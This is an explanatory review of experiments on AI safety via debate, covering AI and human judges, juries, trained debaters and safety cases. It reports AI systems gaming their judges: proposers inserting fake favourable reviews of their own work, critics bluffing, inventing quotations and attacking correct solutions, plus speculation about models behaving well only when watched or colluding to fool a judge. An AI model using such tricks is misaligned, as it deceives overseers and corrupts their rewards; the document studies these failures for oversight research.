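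The study used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A program can check the answers to both, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution.

They measured the judges by macro-F1, because simple accuracy flatters a judge who approves everything. For each label, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculate

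F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two results. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who approves all of them is 70% accurate. Her F1 is 0.82 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", because she never catches a mistake, so her macro-F1 is only 0.41. Another judge approves 60 of the correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones. Her accuracy is 80%, which seems only slightly better, but her macro-F1 is 0.76.

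The table shows how many points (hundredths) of macro-F1 the judge gained from debate compared with open consultancy. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves, with and without a critic.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
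| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Grids | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges and made no significant difference to the other two. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, and Elasky and colleagues treat that as the safer estimate. The three judges improved most at recognising wrong solutions. They approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions than in open consultancy and rejected correct ones about as often. A second consultant did not have the same effect on the programming problems, so the gain came from having a critic and not just from a second model's work.

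Elasky and colleagues found that two things distinguished the successful pairs. One was that the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was about as good at this as a judge who had seen only the solution, so it had nothing to add, even though all five models were better at checking solutions than at producing them.

The other was that the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. A successful judge might trace the program on the critic's example input to see whether it failed. The two unsuccessful judges became less careful once a critic had spoken. They tended to report what each side had said, weigh the two accounts, and pick one.

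Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either one is enough by itself. Five pairs is also a small sample for a general rule. The grid puzzles were much harder for the judges than the programming problems, so the difference may partly reflect the tasks or the models' general ability.

The successful judges came within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. A developer could therefore have got nearly the same result from the critic alone, as long as the critic gave its best answer. These critics had little incentive to do otherwise, since they chose their own side and nobody had trained them to win. They mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, and seldom invented objections to correct ones. A critic rewarded for objecting would be a much harder test for the judge.

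### Longer debates did not help

Rebuttals added little. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's first response gave the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The DeepMind team likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. Khan and colleagues found that their best AI judge did about as well after one or two rounds as after six, while weaker judges became less accurate in long debates. Letting human judges ask the debaters questions did not help either.

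This fits poorly with the theory, in which a long debate lets a weak judge decide questions that a short debate can't. But debates in the theory, like the one about the ledger, narrow the dispute at every turn until the judge can check what is left. The models in these experiments could argue however they liked. If the critic gave its best objection at once, later turns could only repeat it, and more turns gave the judge more to read without making the question easier to decide if the debaters never narrowed the dispute. These results count against free-form rebuttals, but they don't show whether requiring debaters to narrow the dispute would help.

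### People did better, and AI judges mostly did not

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked whether debate can correct what a judge already believes. They wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true claim is that the United States banned them, which limited an existing market. The false claim is that the government funded exploratory research and later concluded that the flights were not viable.

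Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one claim in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a claim and stated their confidence before the debate and again afterwards. The study collected final judgements from 507 people across five experiments, but its main result comes from 92 of them, who each read one debate and decided alone. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change.

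Of the 54 people who started with the false claim, 19 switched to the true one. Of the 38 who started with the true claim, only 4 switched to the false one, so people were not just changing their answers at random. Even so, their final accuracy was only a little above the 50% that guessing would produce. Ninety-two people tossing coins would do at least as well about one time in eleven.

Consultancy did not help. Another 80 people talked to a single consultant, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Sixteen of the 39 who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and 18 of the 41 who had been right switched to the wrong one. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The consultant again defended the false claim half the time, so the result shows how easily one adviser can mislead people. It doesn't show that debate would beat an adviser who gave its own opinion.

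Carro and colleagues also say the benefit of a debate appeared to carry over to related questions. After a debate about American policy, for example, they asked some people about a supersonic aircraft's accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question after it. But after a correction for the number of tests, the p-value, which is low when chance is an unlikely explanation, was 1.0, the highest possible value. They point out that 58.4% is close to the 57.6% accuracy of the people who answered about the claim they had seen debated. But the groups were so small that the true difference between them could plausibly be more than 13 points in either direction. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the benefit carries over.

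The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. The table shows their accuracy when they had no special instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
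| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these AI judges, only GPT-5.2's improvement and the sharp drop in accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, are statistically significant. Most of the models already had the facts, so a debate gave them little new information, but it gave a strong speaker three turns to talk them out of the right answer.

Carro and colleagues tried to make the models more like uninformed people by instructing them to hold a general belief, such as that nobody has built a supersonic aircraft. The results were still mixed, with Gemini 2.5 Pro improving from 50.3% to 60.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 staying at about 51%. The researchers also told the judges to change their minds if they heard good enough reasons, so the results may partly reflect how a model handles two conflicting instructions rather than how a debate changes a belief.

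### Panels of judges

A panel might correct the errors of a single judge. Carro and colleagues put people's answers into groups of three and counted the majority as the group's answer. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when confident answers were given more weight. The members of these groups never met. People who did discuss the debate with each other were no more accurate afterwards. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

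Discussion did more harm on some AI panels. Carro and colleagues set up panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, telling some copies to start from a true belief and others from a false one. After reading the debate, the judges discussed it for three rounds. On three-judge panels, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, minority judges changed their answers 54% of the time, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

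On three-judge panels, minority judges with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. On seven-judge panels, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. This happened even though minority judges with the right answer were more confident on average. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in this setting, but the difference had a p-value of 0.22 in an analysis that accounted for confidence, so it could be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that judges are influenced by the majority.

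The pattern reversed when the panel members were different models with different invented backgrounds. On seven-judge panels of this kind, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. It is unclear whether the models or the backgrounds made the difference. Copies of one model probably make many of the same mistakes, so seven copies provide much less information than seven independent judges would.

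### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments compare debate with different things. Judges nearly always do better after a debate than after hearing a consultant who has to lie half the time. Debate has a much smaller advantage, or none, over letting judges answer alone, giving them the quotations, or letting them hear an adviser's own opinion. The results also depend on the measure. The DeepMind team's judges were no more accurate overall after debate than after open consultancy, but they were better at catching mistakes, which raises the score on Elasky and colleagues' measure.

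The remaining differences depend mostly on whether the speakers can give the judge useful information she lacks. In the experiments with stories, they could give her genuine quotations. In the successful programming debates, the critic could give her an example on which the program failed. Carro and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results. Their human judges did not know the facts and could learn them from the debate, while the AI judges usually knew them already.

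This also explains why a larger gap between speaker and judge can help or hurt. The judge has nothing to learn if there is no gap, as when Gemini 1.5 Pro judged itself, but she may be unable to use what she hears if the gap is too large, as seems to have happened to the weakest judges in several experiments. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied the effect of the gap in four contests, including debate, the party game Mafia and the detection of sabotaged code. Elasky and colleagues report that debate gave the overseer the best chance of success for a given difference in skill, but that the overseer's chances fell in every contest as the system it supervised became stronger.

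But the size of the gap can't be the whole explanation. People were probably further behind Claude Opus 4.5 than most of the AI judges were, yet they benefited more. A person who has never heard of the ban on supersonic flights can understand it as soon as somebody mentions it, but a small model that can't follow a program gains nothing from being told where the program fails.

The judge's prior beliefs also matter. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) ran debates about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people are more likely to have made up their minds. According to Carro and colleagues, the human judges in that study started out more accurate than their own and gained less from debate. But that study's AI judges, which were given invented personal backgrounds, did better than its human judges, whereas Carro and colleagues' AI judges with implanted beliefs were about as accurate as humans.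 Carro and colleagues suspect that the two methods differ in how far they override what the model knows. If so, part of the disagreement about AI judges comes from how researchers make a well-informed model behave like an ignorant one. Experiments on judges who really don't know the answer would avoid this problem.

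## Does training AI systems to win debates make them honest?

In most of those experiments, nobody had trained the speakers to win. When a developer trains a model on a judge's verdicts, a trick that persuades the judge gets the same reward as good evidence. The model might then learn to win whether or not it is right, which was Plato's complaint about eristic.

An opponent could make tricks less effective. Suppose a proposer that can't prove a step learns to write "this is well known", and the judge accepts it. If nobody objects, training makes the phrase more common. But a critic that gains whatever reward the proposer loses does better by pointing out that the step has no proof. The critic keeps training too, so it can learn to spot the proposer's new tricks. However, the same judge determines the critic's reward, so the critic may also learn tricks.

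Whether training makes a system "honest" also depends on what the word means. A system can give accurate answers, which is all Buhl and colleagues mean by "honest". It can argue honestly, without misleading the judge about the evidence. Or it can have honest motives, so that it would tell the truth even if lying would bring a greater reward. Honesty in one sense doesn't guarantee honesty in the others. A witness who fears cross-examination may give accurate answers without honest motives, and a lawyer may use dishonest arguments to win an acquittal for an innocent client.

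### The first trained debaters

Ansh Radhakrishnan's attempt to train debaters in 2023 did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an eight-billion-parameter model to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. The model wrote pairs of speeches for the same side, and training favoured whichever speech made the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, more confident in that side.

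The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version it started from, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained without an opponent also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. The debaters learned to quote the story more, while the consultants mostly repeated quotations they had already used.

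The debaters' replies to each other added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two speeches by debaters who had not seen each other's arguments. Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer to defend, so they could not test whether debate training leads a model to propose better answers.

### Competition mathematics, with and without a critic

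In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether training a model to win debates makes it honest. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The model played both the proposer, which wrote solutions, and the critic, which attacked them. It could reason before each statement, and neither the judge nor the other player saw this reasoning.

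The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the researchers left unchanged. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker model for most of the experiment.

All the problems had known answers, which the researchers used to measure progress but not to train the debaters. For comparison, they also trained the model without a critic, and trained it once with rewards from the answer key instead of the judge. The table shows the highest accuracy each kind of training reached on problems the model had not trained on.

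| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of what the developers lost by using a judge instead of the answer key:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The gain of two percentage points is small and is based on four training runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this figure is too high because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

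After accuracy peaked, the judge without a critic approved more and more solutions while fewer and fewer were correct. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This difference matters more than the peak itself because a developer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

To measure how well the judge was doing, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

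MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge approves TP correct solutions and FP incorrect ones, and rejects TN incorrect solutions and FN correct ones. The result is 1 if the judge makes no mistakes and 0 if its verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 65 of these and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well its verdicts match the correct ones, is 0.63. After more training, the proposer still gets 70 right, but the judge now approves 69 of them and 27 of the wrong ones. Its MCC has fallen to 0.20, even though the rise in its approval rate from 75% to 96% could be mistaken for progress. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

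Some of this stability may come from slower training. To keep the two players balanced, the researchers made each adjustment to the debating model a quarter of the usual size, and only half of the training taught it to solve problems. Slower training would delay judge hacking even if the critic had no effect. But when the researchers paired earlier and later versions of the two players, they found little sign that either was still improving after about 40% of the training, so slower training is probably not the whole explanation. They also saw no clear sign of the players cycling through the same strategies, as the designers of debate had feared.

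### What the proposer did when nobody objected

Without a critic, the proposer learned to add favourable reviews of its own solutions, written in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

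In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order. Whenever the secretary has time, she types the letter on top. Before lunch she mentions that she has typed letter 8. In how many different orders might she type the remaining letters?

The proposer reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile, which makes 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possible sets. It assumed that letter 9 arrives next and that she types it first, so each set has only one order. No critic was taking part, but the proposer then made up a review in which "Bob", the critic's name in the experiment, "can't find flaws". The judge accepted the answer.

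But letter 9 may arrive later, or she may already have typed it. If letters 2 and 5 remain on the pile, she could type 9-5-2, 5-9-2, 5-2-9 or just 5-2. In general, k letters left on the pile allow k + 2 orders. Adding these up over all possible sets of remaining letters gives 704, not 128. A real critic could have shown the judge the mistake just by mentioning the order 5-9-2.

When the proposer trained against a critic, it did not develop these habits, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic sometimes worked as intended. In one debate, the proposer minimized an expression using a value for which an equation has only one real root, although the problem required three positive roots. The critic explained the error in fewer than 100 words, and the judge rejected the answer.

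### What the critic learned

In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic's attacks grew longer until it won on almost every problem. The judge tended to believe long critiques. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs. They then told the critic to write no more than 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward if it wrote more. The proposer's accuracy held up under each limit, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

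The word limit stops only one of the critics' tricks. They also wrote in bold and capital letters, insisted that the judge must reject a solution because of its catastrophic, irrefutable flaw, and objected to harmless ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The limit may also leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and rules, debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

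The researchers tried asking the critic to be honest. In an "Honest Broker" prompt, they told it that its first duty was to the truth and that it should confirm correct solutions. In an "Incentive-Aligned" prompt, they told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution or, if it found no mistake, to point the judge to the part that most needed checking and avoid saying that the solution was correct. Critics with either prompt eventually learned the same attacks and quibbles. They often conceded early in training but rarely did later. The critic received more reward when the judge rejected the solution, and this influenced its behavior more than the prompt did.

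One remedy is to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict instead of for winning. Kenton and colleagues tried this, using an answer key to determine the right verdict and a proposer that they did not train. The critic improved only slowly. In a separate run, it learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task, so the difficulty seems to be convincing the judge. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its verdicts may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from. This remedy also needs an answer key, which developers won't have for the tasks where they most need debate.

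Wells and colleagues (2026) had trained a proposer and a critic on easier competition problems, with similar results. In the version with four turns, the critic first said that the solution appeared correct, then called it incorrect in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge, a much smaller model, increasingly rejected correct solutions. A stronger judge made the same mistake, but more gradually. Yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising. With the weak judge, it ended up between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained with the right answers. Wells and colleagues ran each version only once, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

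Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of the problems before training, and restricted how long it could reason. This may help explain why one experiment found less judge hacking with a critic and the other found more. Kenton and colleagues also focus on comparing a judge who hears a critic with one who doesn't, while the most striking result in Wells and colleagues' experiment is that the judge got worse over the course of the debates. The two studies largely agree on how the critic behaved.

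### How bad arguments can produce good answers

A proposer can improve even while the critic misleads the judge, because training compares the proposer's solutions with each other. Suppose that, after a fair critique, the judge approves 90% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones. A misleading critic might reduce these figures to 30% and 10%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but they still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, so training still favours them. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, correct and wrong solutions earn the same reward, and the proposer learns nothing about mathematics.

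Kenton and colleagues therefore don't require the critic to be honest. After training, developers keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The critic makes the strongest case it can, like a lawyer, and may even lie, as long as this leads the proposer to give correct answers. On this view, Plato's complaint about eristic doesn't apply to the critic, because nobody will take its advice.

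The argument is reasonable if accurate answers are the only goal, but it has two limits. First, lies leave less room for real objections, and a judge who has heard many false alarms may ignore a true one. Second, Kenton and colleagues trained a single model as both proposer and critic, so the system that developers would release has also practised bluffing as a critic. Its answers as a proposer did not show the tricks it had learned without a critic, but we can't infer from this how it would behave in a third role.

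### A weaker judge, and players told to misbehave

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its assessment to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the proposer quickly learned to exploit this judge. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critic helped more, raising the proposer's accuracy almost to the level it had reached with the stronger judge and a critic. Allowing the same reply had not helped when the judge was stronger.

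This is some of the best evidence that a longer debate can make up for a weaker judge. But the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the proposer replied with accusations and text in capital letters. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw the proposer's reply.

In other runs, the researchers told the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. It did so at first, though sometimes clumsily, as when it wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training, with or without a critic, it ignored the instruction and reached about the same accuracy as proposers with ordinary instructions. With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. The critic kept inventing mistakes throughout training, and the judge often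 accepted them, but the proposer's accuracy still recovered.

In all these runs, the reward influenced behaviour more than the instructions did. A proposer learned to give correct answers despite being told to give wrong ones, and a critic learned to quibble although it had been told to be honest. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test of misbehaviour, because training can override a prompt more easily than a habit or goal that a model acquired in earlier training. A system with such a goal might also answer correctly during training because it expects to be able to answer differently later.

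### Does the critic have to be trained?

The hope described at the start depends on a critic that learns alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested whether the critic's improvement helps, without training any models. In its 2026 experiments, a model wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer chose its most convincing solution from a sample of, say, ten, and the critic chose its most damaging critique. This method, called best-of-N, imitates the way training favours successful behaviour.

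Suppose a model writes three programs, and only program A works.

| Program | Judge's confidence, no critique | Judge's confidence after the most damaging critique |
|---|---|---|
| A (works) | 70% | 65% |
| B (fails) | 90% | 30% |
| C (fails) | 40% | 20% |

If the judge sees only the programs, the proposer does best by offering B, which looks good but fails. Letting the critic reply makes A the proposer's best choice.

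Arcadia Alignment found that in programming problems and formal mathematical proofs, choosing solutions to please the judge made them less accurate unless there was a critic. On grid puzzles, this raised accuracy even without a critic. Letting the proposer reply to the critic helped further in programming and on the puzzles but hurt in the proofs. A proposer without a critic still did worse than debate in programming and on the puzzles, but not in the proofs, when it could use as much text to reason as a whole debate would take.

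It made no significant difference whether the critic chose its most damaging critique or gave any critique. If that is also true in training, developers could use an untrained critic and avoid much of the judge hacking by critics. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not train alongside the proposer produced results similar to those with no critic, or worse.

The two findings may be compatible, because best-of-N chooses separately for each problem, whereas in training a proposer that finds a trick on one problem can use it on all the others. Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that tricks carry over more easily than mathematics does. A model trained on the judge's verdicts earned almost as much reward on new problems as on familiar ones, while a model trained on the answer key did much better on the familiar ones. A critic that doesn't learn may be good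 enough until the proposer finds a trick that fools it every time.

Arcadia Alignment also can't rule out a modest benefit from a better critic. The main comparison used only 28 problems, and each took about 52,500 calls to the debating model. The debaters could not reason privately, so a critic sometimes raised several false objections before it found a real one, and by then the judge had stopped believing it.

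### Would a jury be harder to fool?

Human judges also have weaknesses that a trained debater might find. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments in a manipulative style, for example by padding them or adding jargon. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was accusing the right person.

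The other side's speeches stayed the same, so that side had no chance to point out the manipulation. The researchers also kept only versions that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. The experiment therefore shows that style can sway people even when they hear both sides, but not how well a trained opponent could protect them.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) share UK AISI's worry that debaters will exploit a judge's systematic mistakes, and argue that a varied jury might reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues tested part of this proposal and found that enlarging a panel of AI judges from three to seven did not significantly improve its verdicts.

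A jury helps only if its members make different mistakes. Nine judges who are each right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will reach the right majority verdict 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how closely the mistakes of AI jurors are related, with 0 meaning that they are independent and 1 that the jurors always err together. For juries made of copies of one Qwen3 model, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 on one set of questions. For copies of MiniMax models, which were better judges, it was about 0.7. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among n jurors into a number of independent votes:

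n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nine jurors whose votes have a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.05 independent voters, or 1.36 if the correlation is 0.7. Mixing different models helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that its best single judge did better than the whole panel, because the other judges' votes mostly repeated each other and diluted the best judge's vote in the majority.

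These studies measured how often juries are wrong on ordinary questions. A debater trained against a jury can look for questions and arguments that mislead most jurors at once. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for fixed positions and could not do this, so a jury that did well in their experiment might still do badly against a trained debater.

Better judges should also help. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a score for how much padding swayed the judge fell from 0.55 with the smallest model as judge to about 0.13 with the MiniMax models. But some bias remained, and Kenton and colleagues expect strongly trained models to find the flaws in any fixed source of rewards unless something in the training prevents it.

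### From accurate answers to a safe system

Buhl and colleagues sketched how debate training could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system will not cause serious harm in a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research by reporting false results. The developers train the agent through debate and keep training it while it works. The argument depends on four claims.

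| Claim | What the training experiments add |
|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate | Both players improved and then levelled off in mathematics, but the critic owed some of its wins to tricks |
| An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest | Proposers gave more accurate answers, but critics did not argue honestly |
| The agent will not become much less honest in use | No direct evidence |
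| The use can tolerate some errors | No direct evidence |

The second claim is the most important, and the results support it only if "honest" means that the proposer's answers are correct. Even then, the evidence comes mainly from mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong and a critic can often point to a specific mistake. It may be much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one in open-ended research. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment also only had to decide whether the final answer was correct, so a proposer could win with bad reasoning. Reasoning matters more when the proposer is a research agent, because its employers may build on that reasoning.

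The safety case also assumes that the agent doesn't avoid good answers or arguments during training. The runs in which the proposer overcame an instruction to be wrong are encouraging, but that proposer was not trying to resist training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the argument also assumes that training converges and that obfuscated arguments don't defeat the critic. The mathematics runs give some support to the assumption about convergence, but they hardly test the one about obfuscated arguments, because the solutions were short enough for a critic to go through.

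None of the experiments measured motives, but Kenton and colleagues suggest how debate might affect them indirectly. If a coding model earns rewards by altering the tests its program has to pass, it may learn that the end justifies the means in other situations too. A critic that exposes the cheating would prevent it from learning this. This is a plausible reason to want accurate rewards, but the researchers measured accuracy in mathematics and left deception and similar behaviour to later work.

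They also accept that two copies of a system that already has dishonest aims might cooperate to fool the judge, so they propose starting with models that are not yet inclined to do this and using debate to keep them that way.

The third claim, that honesty lasts, is uncertain because developers discard the critic after training and keep the proposer. During training, the prompt warned the proposer that an opponent would examine its solution for errors, so it may have learned to answer correctly only when it expects a reply. Such a proposer may stop answering correctly once the critic is gone, but in every debate it would look the same as one that answers correctly regardless. Buhl and colleagues' plan to continue training during use would help, since the agent would still face an opponent at least some of the time.

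The fourth claim is that the remaining errors can do only limited harm. A research agent that gets one experiment in a hundred wrong may be acceptable if others repeat the important ones. But if a single false result could cause a disaster, that error rate is safe only if the agent doesn't choose which results to get wrong.

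## Would Socratic rules make AI debate better at finding the truth?

The trained critics learned to bluff and quibble because their reward depended only on the judge's verdict. When Socrates met people who argued to win, he asked them to say what they believed, keep their answers short, concede if they were wrong, and take a turn in the other role. AI researchers have tested something close to each of these rules, but few had Plato in mind. The comparisons below are therefore interpretations, and some are loose.

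### Saying what you believe

A developer can tell a model to be sincere but can't check that it obeys. The closest rule a developer can enforce is to let each debater choose its position. Most debate experiments assigned positions instead, so the "honest" debater was the one that had to defend the right answer. It may not have believed that answer, and its opponent may have sincerely believed the wrong one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* that a debater that defends a falsehood it believes isn't lying. Experiments with assigned positions therefore don't quite test whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

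Researchers tried to find out what four models believed before the models debated. They asked each model 300 questions that have no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas. Each question was asked five times and then reworded and asked again. The researchers dropped every question on which rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145, and treated a model's usual answer as its belief. They call this method relatively weak. A model may answer consistently only out of habit, without believing the answer.

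In some debates, a model could choose its side after reading a description of the judge. The researchers wrote the description to suggest someone who would disagree with the model. The models often chose the side this judge would favour, but without a description they rarely argued against their own belief. So letting speakers choose their position does not guarantee sincerity, because a speaker trying to win will choose whatever the judge already favours. Organisers can withhold information about the judge, but a model trained for a long time on one judge's verdicts will probably learn that judge's preferences anyway.

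The debaters won more often when they defended what they believed, and Carro and colleagues take this to support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that the judge tended to share the debaters' beliefs, so a debater defending its own belief was also defending the side the judge preferred. The judge, a weaker model, chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating it, so much of the outcome must have depended on the question or on the judge's own opinion. Because the questions have no right answers, the experiment also can't show whether sincere debaters lead a judge to the truth.

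Another model compared arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own belief. It rated the arguments against that belief as clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence. Mill expected the reverse when he wrote that people should hear opposing views from those who hold them. An assigned advocate may therefore make a good case for a position it doesn't believe.

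When speakers choose their positions, both may also pick the same wrong answer. Assigning positions avoids this as long as the right answer is among the options. The DeepMind team's "open debate" is a compromise in which only one speaker chooses.

### Sincere and role-played dissent among people

Psychologists have found a clearer benefit from sincerity in human groups. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Everyone favoured a low sum. In some groups, participants then read messages from a member arguing for a high one. Some believed this was the member's real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate.

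The arguments were identical because the experimenters had written them in advance. People who thought the dissent was real then considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the opinion they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a more believable devil's advocate would do better. Some groups didn't know what the advocate really thought, some knew she disagreed with what she was saying, and some knew she agreed with it. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Only those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions. Even an advocate known to believe her own argument had no such effect once the experimenter had asked her to play the role.

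Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a part, since they can't persuade that person to change position. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports a similar result from an experiment with 201 managers and employees. Groups of three tended to look for information that supported the option they already preferred. Real disagreement within the group reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

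These experiments measured people's thoughts, their solutions and their search for information, but not whether they found the truth. The speakers' words were the same, so the benefit came from what listeners believed about the speaker. An AI debater can easily claim to be sincere, and if judges listened more carefully to speakers that seemed sincere, training would produce models that seemed sincere. The findings are more useful for running committees than for designing AI debates, but they raise the possibility that judges think less carefully when they know the positions were assigned. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of judges the same transcript and telling only one group about the assignment.

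### Giving way

The next rule is that a speaker should concede when it is wrong. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic could agree with the proposer and both could win the same debate, so the critic lost nothing by endorsing a correct solution. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, the critic gained only what the proposer lost, and it stopped conceding regardless of its instructions. The researchers also tried allowing draws in preliminary runs, but these did no better than training without a critic, and some did worse.

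A made-up example shows why an instruction to concede is not enough. Suppose a critic gets a reward of 1 if the judge rejects the solution and 0 otherwise. A sound objection convinces the judge 80% of the time, and a spurious one 20% of the time. If the critic concedes, the judge approves the solution and the critic gets 0, whereas even a spurious objection gets it 0.2 on average. The critic therefore does best by attacking every solution, including those it has identified as correct.

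Now suppose that someone checks one attack in ten and fines the critic F for each spurious one. If the critic thinks that its objection has a probability p of being sound, its average reward for attacking is

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) − 0.1(1 − p)F

With a fine of 4, this comes to p − 0.2, so the critic should attack only if it is more than 20% sure of its objection. With a fine of 12, the threshold rises to 56%. The heavier fine deters more spurious attacks, but it also deters a critic that is only 50% sure it has found a real mistake.

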